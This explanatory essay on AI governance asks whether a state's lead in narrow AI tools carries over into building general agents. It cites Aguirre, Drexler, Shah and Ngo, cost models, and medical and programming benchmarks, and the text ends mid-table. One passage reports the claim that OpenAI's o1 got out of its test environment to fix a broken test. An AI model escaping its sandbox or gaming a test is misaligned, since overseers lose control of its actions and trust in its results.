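# Whether a lead in narrow AI tools converts into a lead in building general agents

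## What does it mean for a lead in AI tools to carry over to general agents?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems range from narrow tools, such as programs that play chess or predict the shapes of proteins, to general agents, which pursue goals on their own over many steps and across most kinds of intellectual work. Some writers on AI policy want states to build powerful tools but not general agents, because they expect agents to be far harder to control.

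Some states would enter a tools-only agreement with better AI tools than others, such as software for designing drugs or finding flaws in a rival's computer networks. A lagging state might see no way to catch up. It could then consider defection, which means building a general agent in breach of the agreement, in the hope of drawing level in one step. That hope makes sense only if the leader's advantage in tools is of little use in building agents. If the lead converts, meaning that the advantage carries over to agents, the leader can respond by building its own agent and will probably finish first. How far such leads convert therefore affects how stable a tools-only agreement would be.

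### Where the line runs between a tool and a general agent

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre sorts AI systems by their autonomy (how independently they act), generality (how wide a range of tasks they cover) and intelligence (how well they do those tasks). He counts a system as strong in autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. A system is strong in generality if it can do a wide range of tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for, and can learn new ones. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

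By these criteria, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is intelligent but not general. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, is general but not autonomous or, by Aguirre's standard, intelligent. A self-driving car is autonomous but not general. Aguirre thinks the danger is acute when a system is strong in all three properties. In March 2025 he thought only humans had that combination, though AI companies were already turning toward agents.

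His proposal ties the rules for a system to the number of properties in which it is strong:

| Strong in | Conditions for training | Conditions for release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None of the three | None | None |
| One (AlphaFold, GPT-4) | None | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Prior approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees limits on major harm, and a permanent off-switch |
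| Any system above the compute caps | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Compute means the chips and calculations used to train and run AI. The caps are 10^27 arithmetic operations for training a system and 10^20 operations a second for running it. Leading models of the time had taken about 10^25 to 10^26 operations to train, so the training cap allowed runs about ten times larger than the largest of these. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the caps as better algorithms get more ability out of each operation.

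Below the caps, he would allow general agents only with guaranteed limits on harm, which present methods cannot provide. As a financial deterrent, he would also make developers of systems strong in all three properties liable for any harm, regardless of fault. Systems that are weak, narrow or passive would fall under ordinary liability. A tools-only agreement between states would be simpler and stricter, because it would forbid general agents of any size.

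Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, makes the best-known case for building AI tools instead of racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a general agent at human level or above). He calls this a suicide race because researchers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, so both sides lose no matter who finishes first. He argues that tools can supply almost everything people want from AI, including new medicines, safer roads and cleaner energy. He expects the United States and China each to forbid uncontrollable systems at home out of self-interest, much as they regulate drugs and aircraft, and then to press other countries to do the same. He defines a tool as AI that people can control and that helps them reach specific goals, which is looser than Aguirre's test. Critics reply that this definition assumes we can tell which systems people can control, and nobody can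 yet do that with confidence for broad assistants.

Neither physicist asks states to stop competing in tools. *Engineering the future*, Keep The Future Human's web version of a chapter of Aguirre's essay, calls for an American "Apollo project" for controllable AI. The project would include public money for security features on chips, provably secure software and AI-assisted science. A state that ran such a programme well would widen its lead while keeping to the agreement.

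### How developers make an agent

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Data are the examples from which a system learns. Algorithms are the procedures, written as source code, that determine a system's structure and how it learns. AI also needs people who know how to combine these three inputs. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to restrict, but compute comes from chips, which are physical goods from a few suppliers, and a government can keep them from a rival. Some data are also hard for rivals to get because their owners keep them private. An advantage based on data that rivals cannot obtain is called a data moat.

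Today's agents begin as neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly so that the network scores better at some task. A language model's task is to predict the next fragment of text, and its training text amounts, in Aguirre's description, to a large fraction of all the good writing in existence. Because that text records people doing thousands of different things, the network has to pick up much of what they were doing to predict it well, even though the task sounds narrow. The result is a base model, which is trained on broad data before anyone adapts it to particular tasks.

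Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, people or programs grade the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make well-graded attempts more likely. Developers used this method to train models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

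An agent also needs software that lets it act. Developers connect the model to a web browser, a document editor or a program that runs code, and they write scaffolding, which is code that passes the output of one step to the next or has one copy of the model check another's work. They then train the model again to use these additions well. Reliability is the obstacle throughout, because errors compound from step to step. Aguirre calculates that a system that gets each step right 97 percent of the time will finish a twenty-step task correctly only about half the time (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54).

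### Two kinds of tool

The word "tool" covers two kinds of product. AlphaFold is a purpose-built tool. Its makers trained it from scratch on data from one domain, and it can't be instructed to do unrelated work such as drafting a contract. A coding assistant is usually a restricted general model, which its developer has confined to programming through further training, software or rules. Aguirre lists advanced coding assistants among his examples of tool AI, so his category includes both kinds. His compute accounting does separate them, because it counts the base model's full training compute toward an adapted model's total.

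The kind of tool a state leads in could matter a great deal for whether its lead converts. A state that leads in programs like AlphaFold has specialised data and specialists, whereas one that leads in coding assistants already owns a base model and could get a good part of the way to an agent by lifting the model's restrictions. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by contrast, describes a superintelligence project as highly distinguishable from civilian AI. That description fits much better if civilian AI consists of programs like AlphaFold than if it consists of coding assistants.

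### The lagging state's argument

Suppose two states have signed a tools-only agreement and one is well ahead. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, analyses a similar case, a cap on training compute that binds the NATO countries and China. He assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and notes that what each party wants from an agreement may depend sensitively on the gap. This figure is for AI models in general, and the gap in specialised tools could be larger or smaller. He also assumes, pessimistically, that no party can switch off another's chips. The main reason to comply is then the damage that a violation would do to a state's reputation, so the lagging state's compliance depends largely on how it weighs that damage against the benefits of a violation.

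That calculation might run as follows. It is an inference, put together from parts that different authors state:

1. The lagging state cannot match the leader's tools one by one. Each tool needs its own data, specialists and testing, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime.
2. A single general agent could do the work of all the tools, or build them.
3. The leader has no head start in general agents, because the agreement has kept it from building any. A contest over agents would therefore start level.

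The argument depends on its third step, which moves from the claim that the leader has no finished agent to the claim that it has no head start. Compliance with the agreement ensures only the first. A state without a finished agent can still have more chips, better engineers and better research software than its rival, and these may make up most of a head start.

The earlier steps are easier to accept. Narrow systems do need fresh training for each new task, as Aguirre points out, so catching up means repeating the work in each domain. On what one agent could do, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, by Sytsma (2025) of the research organisation RAND, cites the independent researcher Gwern for the view that agents inherently outperform tools, and estimates the difference. It simulates one economy in which AI only assists people and another in which agents can replace workers and researchers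 and copy themselves. The agent economy grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average (the median was 2.6) and was about 3.6 times as large by 2045. Part of that gap comes from the set-up, which ties the tool economy to the size of the human population and assumes that the agents are safe. Tools alone raised output in 2045 by only 3 percent compared with having no AI. If that is roughly right, a state that is behind in tools loses little economically, and its main temptation is the much larger gain from agents. Being behind in military tools may matter more, but a growth model can't show whether it does.

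*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) suggests that the stability of any arrangement among states may depend on each state repeatedly asking whether any amount of money would let it sprint to AGI, and concluding that it would not. It also suggests that a state that believes it can sprint has reason to believe its rival can too, which should worry a state considering defection.

Some experimental evidence suggests that being behind leads people to take more risks, but it is weak. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers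 preregistered two predictions, that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful and that a player's general willingness to take risks would predict their choices. The data supported neither. In exploratory analysis, players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, but this result is statistically fragile. When both players had just played safe, the effect of position was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). The opponent's previous move predicted a player's choice much better than position did. Individuals playing a game are also an imperfect proxy for governments.

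A state might keep to a moratorium on superintelligence for reasons unrelated to whether a lead in AI tools converts into a lead in agents. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports critics' claim that each state has an incentive to break a moratorium even if all would gain from keeping it, but uses game theory to show that restraint can serve a state's own interest. *The Manhattan Trap* calls the situation a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to. One reason it gives is that a system strong enough to overwhelm a superpower's military would also threaten the state that built it. A government that took this danger seriously might hold back even if it were sure of starting level with its rivals. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expects policymakers without concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence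 as science fiction, and warns that such complacency may lead states to underestimate the risk of AI escaping control. The leader's head start may be the strongest remaining deterrent for a government that wants agents and does not much fear them.

### Two views of what happens to the lead

One view is that the lead carries over because tools and agents draw on the same inputs. The leader can move its chips from one kind of training to another, its engineers already know how to run large training jobs, and its coding tools can also help write an agent's software. Aguirre describes AI systems that already help to develop their successors. The forum post *llms as a planning overhang* adds that a newly built agent could immediately consult existing tools for forecasting and planning. On that account, good tools would speed up an agent's progress once it existed, and the leader has more of them.

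The opposing view is that a lagging state could get around the leader's data moats by training a general model. Those moats consist of data such as hospital records, factory measurements and driving logs, which protect the leader's tools in medicine, manufacturing and transport. A base model learns mostly from more ordinary text and images, and Sastry and colleagues note that developers often take training data from the internet. A lagging state can collect much of the same material. If a general model trained on it becomes good enough at medicine or manufacturing, the state can compete in those fields without the leader's specialized data. It may also have access to the necessary methods. Aguirre remarks that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, showed that no "special sauce" was necessary to make models reason better by computing for longer.

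These views conflict less than they appear to. The claim about public data concerns one input, while the case for carry-over rests mainly on the others, so a lagging state could have no disadvantage in data and still lose because it lacks chips or engineers. Sastry and colleagues point out that some specialised systems perform impressively with far less compute than the largest models use. A lead in purpose-built tools therefore doesn't prove that a state has the computing power for a general agent, and the lagging state might even have more.

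Conversion can also be partial, in which case it matters how many months of the lead survive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leader and a follower that starts six months behind, distinguishes two ways to measure a lead. Calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how long the leader would stay ahead if it stopped advancing. The two can differ because a follower may make the same progress faster once methods have spread. For a leader that has kept to the agreement while its rival works on an agent, catch-up time is the relevant measure, since it limits how late the leader can discover the defection and still respond. Small differences in timing could be worth a lot. In Sytsma's simulations, each month sooner that self-copying agents arrive is worth roughly 5 percent of a year's economic output.

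## Is a general agent a separate thing to build, or does it grow out of the tools?

A state that lags in narrow tools hopes that a general agent is a separate project, which every state would start from nothing. If an agent instead grows out of tools, a state with enough good tools has already done much of the work. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gave the fullest account of how an agent could grow out of tools. The report started an argument about whether broad ability comes from assembling many narrow systems or from training a single broad one.

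### Services that make new services

Drexler thinks of AI as a growing stock of services, such as translation, image recognition and route planning. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defines a service as a system that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time (Shah, 2019, in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*). A translation service might draw on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology and still only translate text.

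Drexler argues that a collection of AI services can eventually do any task, even though no single service can, because making a new service is also a task. Developers interpret a request, propose designs, build and test a system, watch how it performs and upgrade it. If AI can come to do human tasks in general, it can come to do these as well. Anyone who needs something that no existing service provides can then have the development services build it. He calls this comprehensive AI services, using "comprehensive" in the sense that "general" has in AGI. His early examples were programs from 2017 that searched for better neural network designs and training procedures. People still had to decide what the programs should search through, and he expected that to last for some time.

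On this account, agents add little to what AI services can do. The agent he has in mind is a single system that rewrites and improves itself, which is narrower than a general agent. His services can include stable agents that do bounded jobs. People want AI to drive a car, design a spacecraft or disarm an opponent, and none of these jobs needs every ability at once. Military and economic competition would therefore reward better services, whether or not anyone combined them into one agent. If he is right, a lagging state would gain less from defecting than it expects, because its new agent would do roughly what the leader's services already did.

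He also thinks whoever holds such services could easily build an agent. Comprehensive services "would lower barriers to the development of AGI", and he sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. He thinks automated research could stay spread across many groups, but if private, fast-improving sets of development tools drove the progress, wide gaps could open between the leader and everyone else.

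This supports conversion only for a leader whose tools include tools for developing AI. A state with excellent medical and industrial systems but no AI development services has no tools that would build another such system, let alone an agent. How much today's coding and research tools speed up AI development has to be measured, and they are still well short of the complete set Drexler describes.

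Drexler had suggested that the world could use powerful services to prepare its defences before agents arrived. In the discussion under Shah's summary, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, asked why anyone would wait, since someone could connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and then connect both to the internet so that they could call on other services. Shah replied that Drexler probably wouldn't count the result as an AGI agent. But if it worked, it would be a general agent in the sense that matters for a tools-only agreement. Shah also suspected that long-range planning might be hard to build, because existing methods train systems over limited stretches of time. Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, remarked that a self-driving car, Google Translate, an aircraft designer and a theorem prover don't sound dangerous in combination. A leader in narrow tools could have all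 four without having the planning service that Wei Dai's agent would need.

### Can assembled parts compete?

Shah accepted that services would come first, since structured systems tend to be available sooner and need less compute. He doubted they would stay ahead. In end-to-end training, developers train one network on a whole task instead of building components separately and joining them. By 2019 this approach had overtaken hand-structured systems in computer vision and language processing, and robotics seemed to be following. Shah therefore expected a single integrated system to beat a collection of services at most tasks, once developers had enough compute, data and model capacity to train one.

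Drexler had anticipated this objection. He asks what it would mean to train one system end to end on conversation, driving and AI research, when researchers had struggled to get a network to transfer skills between similar video games. He also thinks that separately trained parts make the whole more robust. For example, children rarely chase balls into the road, so a driving system that learns only from roads will handle that situation badly. Children often chase balls on playgrounds, so the car would work better with a model of human behaviour trained on a wider range of situations. In emails that Shah published with his permission, Drexler added that unified agents seem simpler and more efficient only because people hide the mechanism inside an opaque box.

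Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, doubts that the work can be divided up. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019), he uses his own essay as an example. Writing it required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations, reading and background knowledge, and which changed as he wrote. He can't see how one service could understand the idea while another wrote the essay. He also points out that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, it would be more efficient to build those once, in one system, and that system would start to resemble the agent Drexler thought unnecessary. Ngo agrees that services will probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before a single superhuman system exists. But he expects unified agents to overtake the services eventually,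 because agents will have a more efficient internal structure and will push harder to improve themselves.

In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) favour specialised systems but concede that there is a statistical reason to expect gains from learning many things together. They cite Stein's paradox, which concerns estimating three or more separate quantities from noisy data. Compared with estimating each quantity from its own data alone, some method that uses all the data together always has a total expected squared error at least as low, and sometimes lower. The estimate of a particular quantity can still be worse, so the theorem can't show that a general model will beat the best medical system at medicine. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that the theorem takes only information into account, not the computation required, which may be much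 greater for the general method.

If Shah and Ngo are right, many of the leader's tools lose their value as components when states start competing to build general agents, which somewhat reduces its lead. A state that trains one integrated network has little use for its old translation engine or vision system. It keeps its chips, its engineers and whatever software helps them work, but the tools would serve more as prototypes than as parts of the agent.

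In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson, 2019), the economist Robin Hanson distinguishes lumpy innovation, where a single advance brings a very large gain, from lumpy tasks, where one system has to do many tasks because splitting them up would waste effort. Hanson has long argued that innovation is rarely lumpy enough for one small project to get far ahead of everyone else. He reads Drexler's critics as claiming that tasks are lumpy, and he doubts that as well. Most scholars today reject Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalism would end in a handful of giant firms, because a firm gains from doing a job in-house mainly when the job needs tight coordination or is hard to write a contract for. Hanson expects large AI systems to have plenty of internal structure for similar reasons.

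The claim about innovation matters more for a contest between states. If general agents arrive through hundreds of modest advances in training methods, data preparation and software, no single advance is big enough for the trailing state to catch up, and the state that has collected more of these advances stays ahead.

### What base models changed

Participants in the debate of early 2019 said almost nothing about base models. Drexler's report came out that January, a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, and researchers had only recently begun to adapt broadly trained language models to particular tasks. The report can easily be read as describing a world in which developers train a new model from scratch for each task, starting with the tasks that need the least compute. That may be reasonable when training takes little compute, but it is very wasteful when adequate performance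 takes something like 10^25 operations, because each project uses compute to acquire knowledge that the others have already acquired.

A hypothetical from the later debate shows how much this matters. Suppose that automating any one task costs $1 trillion. If developers start afresh each time, they will automate the most profitable tasks first and reach the rest slowly, as the economy grows. Now suppose that $999 billion of the cost is for a general model, which can then be adapted to each task for $1 billion. Every task after the first would cost a thousandth as much, so developers could go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything.

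That looks like the kind of lump that Hanson doubted, although his doubts are still partly justified. Developers made models more general in stages. GPT-3 was more general than GPT-2, and GPT-4 was more general again. A rough estimate from 2023 was that a model that can automate nearly all human work would need five to ten orders of magnitude more training compute than one that can automate a few valuable tasks. A state trying to get from one to the other would have to pay for several base models in succession, each much larger than the last, and it would learn from each one how to build the next.

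Drexler revisited his report after GPT-4 appeared. He had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, and he acknowledged that a single general technology was now translating, summarising, answering medical questions and writing code. He accepted that general agents might be more directly within reach than he had thought, and that a network with such broad abilities weakened his argument about the complexity of building an agent, though he didn't consider this decisive. He kept the rest of his position. Developers still adapt general models to particular jobs because specialised versions are cheaper to run and more reliable, and he still knew of no persuasive argument that one unified agent is worth more than a team of task-focused ones.

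Shah and Ngo were closer on training, since one network did learn a great many tasks together. Even the example of the child with the ball now supports them, because a base model learns about children from across its training data. Drexler was closer on products, which mostly reach people as services. But developers trained the general part of the system first and then made the tools from it, whereas his report had led readers to expect that they would assemble it from finished tools. They can make an agent from it in much the same way.

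### How short the step is from tool to agent

The charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky described tools and agents as differing in their last instruction. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool then explains its calculation to the user, while an agent carries out the action. For example, Google Maps and a self-driving car both work out a route, which Google Maps displays and the car follows. Programmers can switch a system from one mode to the other if they can separate the calculation from what comes after it.

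Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, quotes this definition and argues that people will keep making the switch. His economic reason is that waiting for human approval slows the process down. If a person takes up half the time needed for a trading decision, improving the program can at most double the overall speed. The better the AI gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person. In chess, human partners at first made computers considerably stronger. By about 2007, more and more victories came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

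Gwern also thinks that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a hard problem and which experiment to try next, while a tool learns only from what its makers supply. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict moves in human games, which made it about as strong as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and learning from the results. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by taking no action, so in principle it should never do worse than one. In practice it needs enough data to learn when not to act, and he concedes that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

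These two arguments differ on how short the step from tool to agent is. If only the last instruction differs, a state could turn its tools into agents in an afternoon, but if acting is a way of learning, a tool that has never acted lacks some of the training a good agent needs. The history of language models partly supports both arguments. Within weeks of OpenAI opening access to GPT-3 in June 2020, someone had connected it to a command line and tried to make it run by itself. Yet AutoGPT, a popular attempt in 2023 to get GPT-4 to pursue goals without supervision, mostly disappointed its users. Connecting the model to other software was quick, but making it reliable took further training, though that is still far less work than creating a base model.

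Companies have strong reasons to do that training. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. It also says that training for effectiveness tends to produce agent-like behaviour whether or not engineers intend it, and cites OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. If that is right, a leader training a very effective tool could move some way towards a general agent while still keeping to the agreement, perhaps without planning to.

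Switching a system from advising to acting makes it more autonomous but not more general. Connecting AlphaFold to a robot that synthesises proteins would produce an automated protein laboratory, which is still a narrow system. A state can get a general agent this way only if the tool already has general ability, and the only tools that do are restricted general models.

### What a lead of 20 tools is worth

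Suppose, using the figures from the hypothetical above, that a leader and a rival are competing to automate 100 tasks. The leader has tools for 20 of them and the rival has none. Assume that a system able to do all 100 would be general enough to serve as the core of an agent.

If every task needs its own model costing $1 trillion, the leader has 80 left to build and needs $80 trillion, while the rival needs $100 trillion. All of the leader's existing tools count toward the general agent, because each one is a finished part of it.

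Now suppose a shared base model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion. A leader with purpose-built tools doesn't own a base model, so it has to buy one and pay for 80 adaptations, for a total of $1,079 billion. The rival buys the same base model and 100 adaptations for $1,099 billion. The leader's head start has shrunk to less than 2 percent of the rival's bill. If the leader originally paid $1 trillion for each of its 20 tools, it spent $20 trillion on work that the rival can now reproduce for $20 billion in adaptations.

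By contrast, a leader whose 20 tools are restricted general models still has the base model it made them all from, so it needs only the 80 remaining adaptations, which cost $80 billion. The rival still needs $1,099 billion, almost fourteen times as much.

| Situation | Leader still needs | Rival needs | Leader's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every task requires a separate model | $80 trillion | $100 trillion | $20 trillion |
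| Shared base model; leader's tools are purpose-built | $1,079 billion | $1,099 billion | $20 billion |
| Shared base model; leader's tools are restricted general models | $80 billion | $1,099 billion | $1,019 billion |

Let *B* be the cost of the base model, *a* the cost of one adaptation and *k* the number of tools the leader holds. Purpose-built tools save the leader *ka*, while restricted general models save it *B* + *ka*. The number of tools hardly matters when *a* is small. A leader with one restricted general model would be about $1 trillion ahead, but a leader with 90 purpose-built tools would be only $90 billion ahead.

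The result depends on adaptation being very cheap. Suppose instead that the base model costs $900 billion and each adaptation $100 billion, so that the first task still costs $1 trillion. The rival then needs $10.9 trillion, compared with $8.9 trillion for a leader with purpose-built tools and $8 trillion for a leader with restricted general models. Both leaders are well ahead, and the kind of tool matters much less. A lead in purpose-built tools is worth more when each field needs more work after the base model is finished.

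The example also leaves out the training in long tasks that an agent needs on top of the 100 adaptations. If that training costs both states the same, the leader's advantage stays the same in dollars but becomes a smaller share of the total. The leader may also pay less for a base model if it has better chips, engineers or research software. Purpose-built tools could help with that if some of them are for designing chips or writing code. The example leaves out time as well. A state can work on many adaptations at once, but it can't start any until it has a base model, so a rival without one would be behind by at least the time it takes to train one, however much it was willing to spend.

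### Which kind of tool states have in 2026

Most AI tools in use in 2026 are restricted versions of general models, or products built on them. Coding assistants, translators, customer-service systems and programs that search or summarise documents are often built on the same few base models. Purpose-built tools still matter in areas such as protein structure, weather forecasting and the processing of radar and other sensor data. Some military tools are also purpose-built, so a state could have a dangerous lead in tools that helps it little in building general agents.

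General and specialised systems can be hard to tell apart from outside. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a system general if outside users can ask it to do a large number of tasks, and specialised if they can't, however complex it is inside. By that test, a coding assistant that refuses every other request is specialised, even if the model underneath could draft a contract or plan an experiment. An agreement that defined tools by what users may ask of them would therefore let the leader keep its base model, the most expensive part of a general agent. The rival would be free to train a base model too, and if it already had one as good as the leader's, the bills in the example would be $80 billion and $100 billion. The leader would then be 20 adaptations ahead, and the rival might reasonably think it could catch up.

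## Do general models overtake systems built on specialised data?

The calculations for 100 tasks assumed that a state with a good base model can adapt it cheaply to each new field. That assumption fails wherever the best systems depend on data that only the leader holds. A lagging state could then finish a general agent and still be behind in the fields where it had hoped to catch up. General models have beaten specialised systems in most comparisons across finance, medicine, programming, mathematics and biology, although few of these tests separate the effect of the data from the effect of a bigger or newer model.

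### How broad training replaces domain data

Software that reads hospital notes needs many non-medical skills, such as making sense of clipped sentences, working out which event came first, converting units and noticing when two statements conflict. A model trained only on hospital notes has to learn these skills from the notes, whereas a base model has already learned them from other writing, where examples are far more plentiful. The base model then only has to learn from the notes what is specific to hospitals. Researchers call this reuse of skills "transfer".

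Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues put numbers on transfer in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021). They trained some models on English text and then on Python, a programming language, and trained others of the same sizes on Python alone. Then they worked out how much extra Python the Python-only models would have needed to catch up. When Python was scarce, the answer roughly followed a formula:

transferred data = *k* × *D*^0.18 × *N*^0.38

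Here *D* is the amount of Python available, *N* is the number of model weights and *k* is a constant. A model ten times larger gets about 2.4 times as much benefit from its earlier training on English (10^0.38), roughly the same increase as from having 100 times as much Python (100^0.18 ≈ 2.3). So a state with a larger model could make up for having much less domain data. The models tested were tiny by present standards, though, and the exponents for medicine or radar could be quite different.

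Public text also covers much of what there is to know in most fields. Potential training material includes textbooks, journals, clinical guidelines, patents, manuals and forum answers, and a private archive repeats a lot of what they contain. For example, ten thousand records of pneumonia patients mostly confirm what a textbook explains in a few pages. The archive gives its owner an advantage only through what the textbook leaves out, which may be a small part of a very large archive.

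In some fields, developers don't need an archive of solutions. A computer can check whether a program runs correctly or a formal proof is valid, so a model can attempt millions of problems and learn from the results.

None of this helps much with unpublished facts, or with skills that depend on measurements that are hard to put into words. Public writing does not contain, for example, the radar echo of a secret aircraft or the settings that make a particular chip factory productive.

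### Finance and medicine

The best-known early language model built on private text came from Bloomberg, the financial data company. Wu, Irsoy and colleagues described it in *BloombergGPT* (March 2023). It had 50 billion weights, and about half of its training text came from Bloomberg's own financial archives. On financial tasks it beat general models of similar size, and also one more than three times as large. But OpenAI had released GPT-4, a general model, two weeks before the paper appeared. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023), Li, Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better than Bloomberg's model on most of the finance tasks where they could compare the two.

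Comparison with models of similar size shows that Bloomberg's data did help. But GPT-4 probably took roughly a hundred times as much compute to train, and that outweighed the benefit of the data. The case is therefore weak evidence about how much private data matters when both sides have equally large models.

A more careful test comes from medicine, and it has been bitterly disputed. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, December 2025) compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products that doctors use to look up evidence and treatments. *Nature Medicine* published a much revised version in June 2026 as *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. It covers newer general models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro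 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The researchers tested the systems on 500 questions from MedQA, which are in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 500 from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations. The general models did better on both. The third test used 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had asked its in-house GPT assistant during ordinary work. Twelve US physicians, three per answer, scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them.

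| System | Mean score (1–4) |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview (search summaries) | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All twelve physicians ranked the three general models above the two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate. They agreed much less about individual answers, though their scores were within a point of each other 89 to 95 percent of the time. UpToDate refused to answer 19 percent of the questions. OpenEvidence had the lowest score for clarity, 2.84, and Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. The researchers found no significant difference between the systems in harmful or invented content.

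The journal's reviewers strongly criticised the first version. One complained that OpenAI had written HealthBench, an OpenAI model had done all the grading, and another OpenAI model was among the top performers. The general models' training data might also have included the public questions. The researchers had queried the general models through programming interfaces but typed questions into the clinical tools' websites, where hidden instructions and length limits could affect the answers.

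Physicians rated answers to 100 hospital questions that had never been public, which largely addresses the complaints about grading and leaked questions. For HealthBench, the researchers replaced the single grader with a panel of three models, but these were the same three models they were testing. They couldn't fix the difference in access, because the clinical tools had no public programming interface. The hospital questions may also be biased, since they came from clinicians who had chosen to ask a GPT assistant. Another reviewer pointed to NOHARM, a benchmark of clinical safety on which a specialised model narrowly beat the best general one.

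*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence called for a retraction after the study was published. The company alleged that the researchers had sought access to its system to power a competing product and had not disclosed this. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, stood by the study and said they had disclosed relevant interests as the rules required. A later preprint ranked OpenEvidence above general models, but the company had helped develop and carry out the data collection and had paid the physicians who judged the answers. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the original study, told Spichak that the hospital questions were the most compelling part of that study. She also thought that fluent, conversational answers would give general models an edge in such ratings.

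A reviewer noted that both clinical products are language models at their core. Their makers promise better performance from extra medical training or from retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model, but they don't publish the designs. The gap could therefore come from a weaker underlying model, poor retrieval or the extra training, and the study can't show which. It compares general models with what are probably restricted general models. OpenEvidence's special material is medical literature, which could give it only a small advantage because general models have been trained on much of it or can find it online. The researchers left web search on for the general models.

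General models also outscored specialised ones in laboratory science, but the comparison has a similar flaw. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions that require reading evidence such as spectra, gel images and microscope pictures. The 24 general models averaged 37.3 percent and the four science-specialised models 25.0 percent. All four specialised models belong to one family, Intern, so the averages may reflect the quality of that family more than the effect of specialised training. Most of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes some of the general models.

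The general models did not do well either. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 54.9 percent, and when Han and colleagues let eleven of the models use tools such as web search, the best score rose only to 56.1 percent. General models may have overtaken these specialists, but neither kind is reliable in this field yet.

### Programming and mathematics

Contest programming gives cleaner results than medicine, because a program either passes the hidden tests or fails them. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a specialised system with a later general one. The specialised system, o1-ioi, began as OpenAI's general reasoning model o1. To prepare it for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, OpenAI gave it more reinforcement learning on programming problems and built a strategy around it by hand:

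1. Split each problem into the subtasks for which the contest awards points.
2. Have the model write 10,000 programs for each subtask.
3. Have it write test inputs as well, run the programs on them, and group the programs that give identical outputs.
4. Rank the groups with a learned scoring function and with penalties for errors.
5. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtasks.

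The later model, o3, was trained with more reinforcement learning but used no strategy of this kind. OpenAI sampled about 1,000 solutions to each problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. The table shows ratings on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and scores at the IOI, where a gold medal required about 360 out of 600 points.

| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024, with 50 submissions |
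| --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 1673 | |
| o1 with extra programming training | 1807 | |
| The same, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | |
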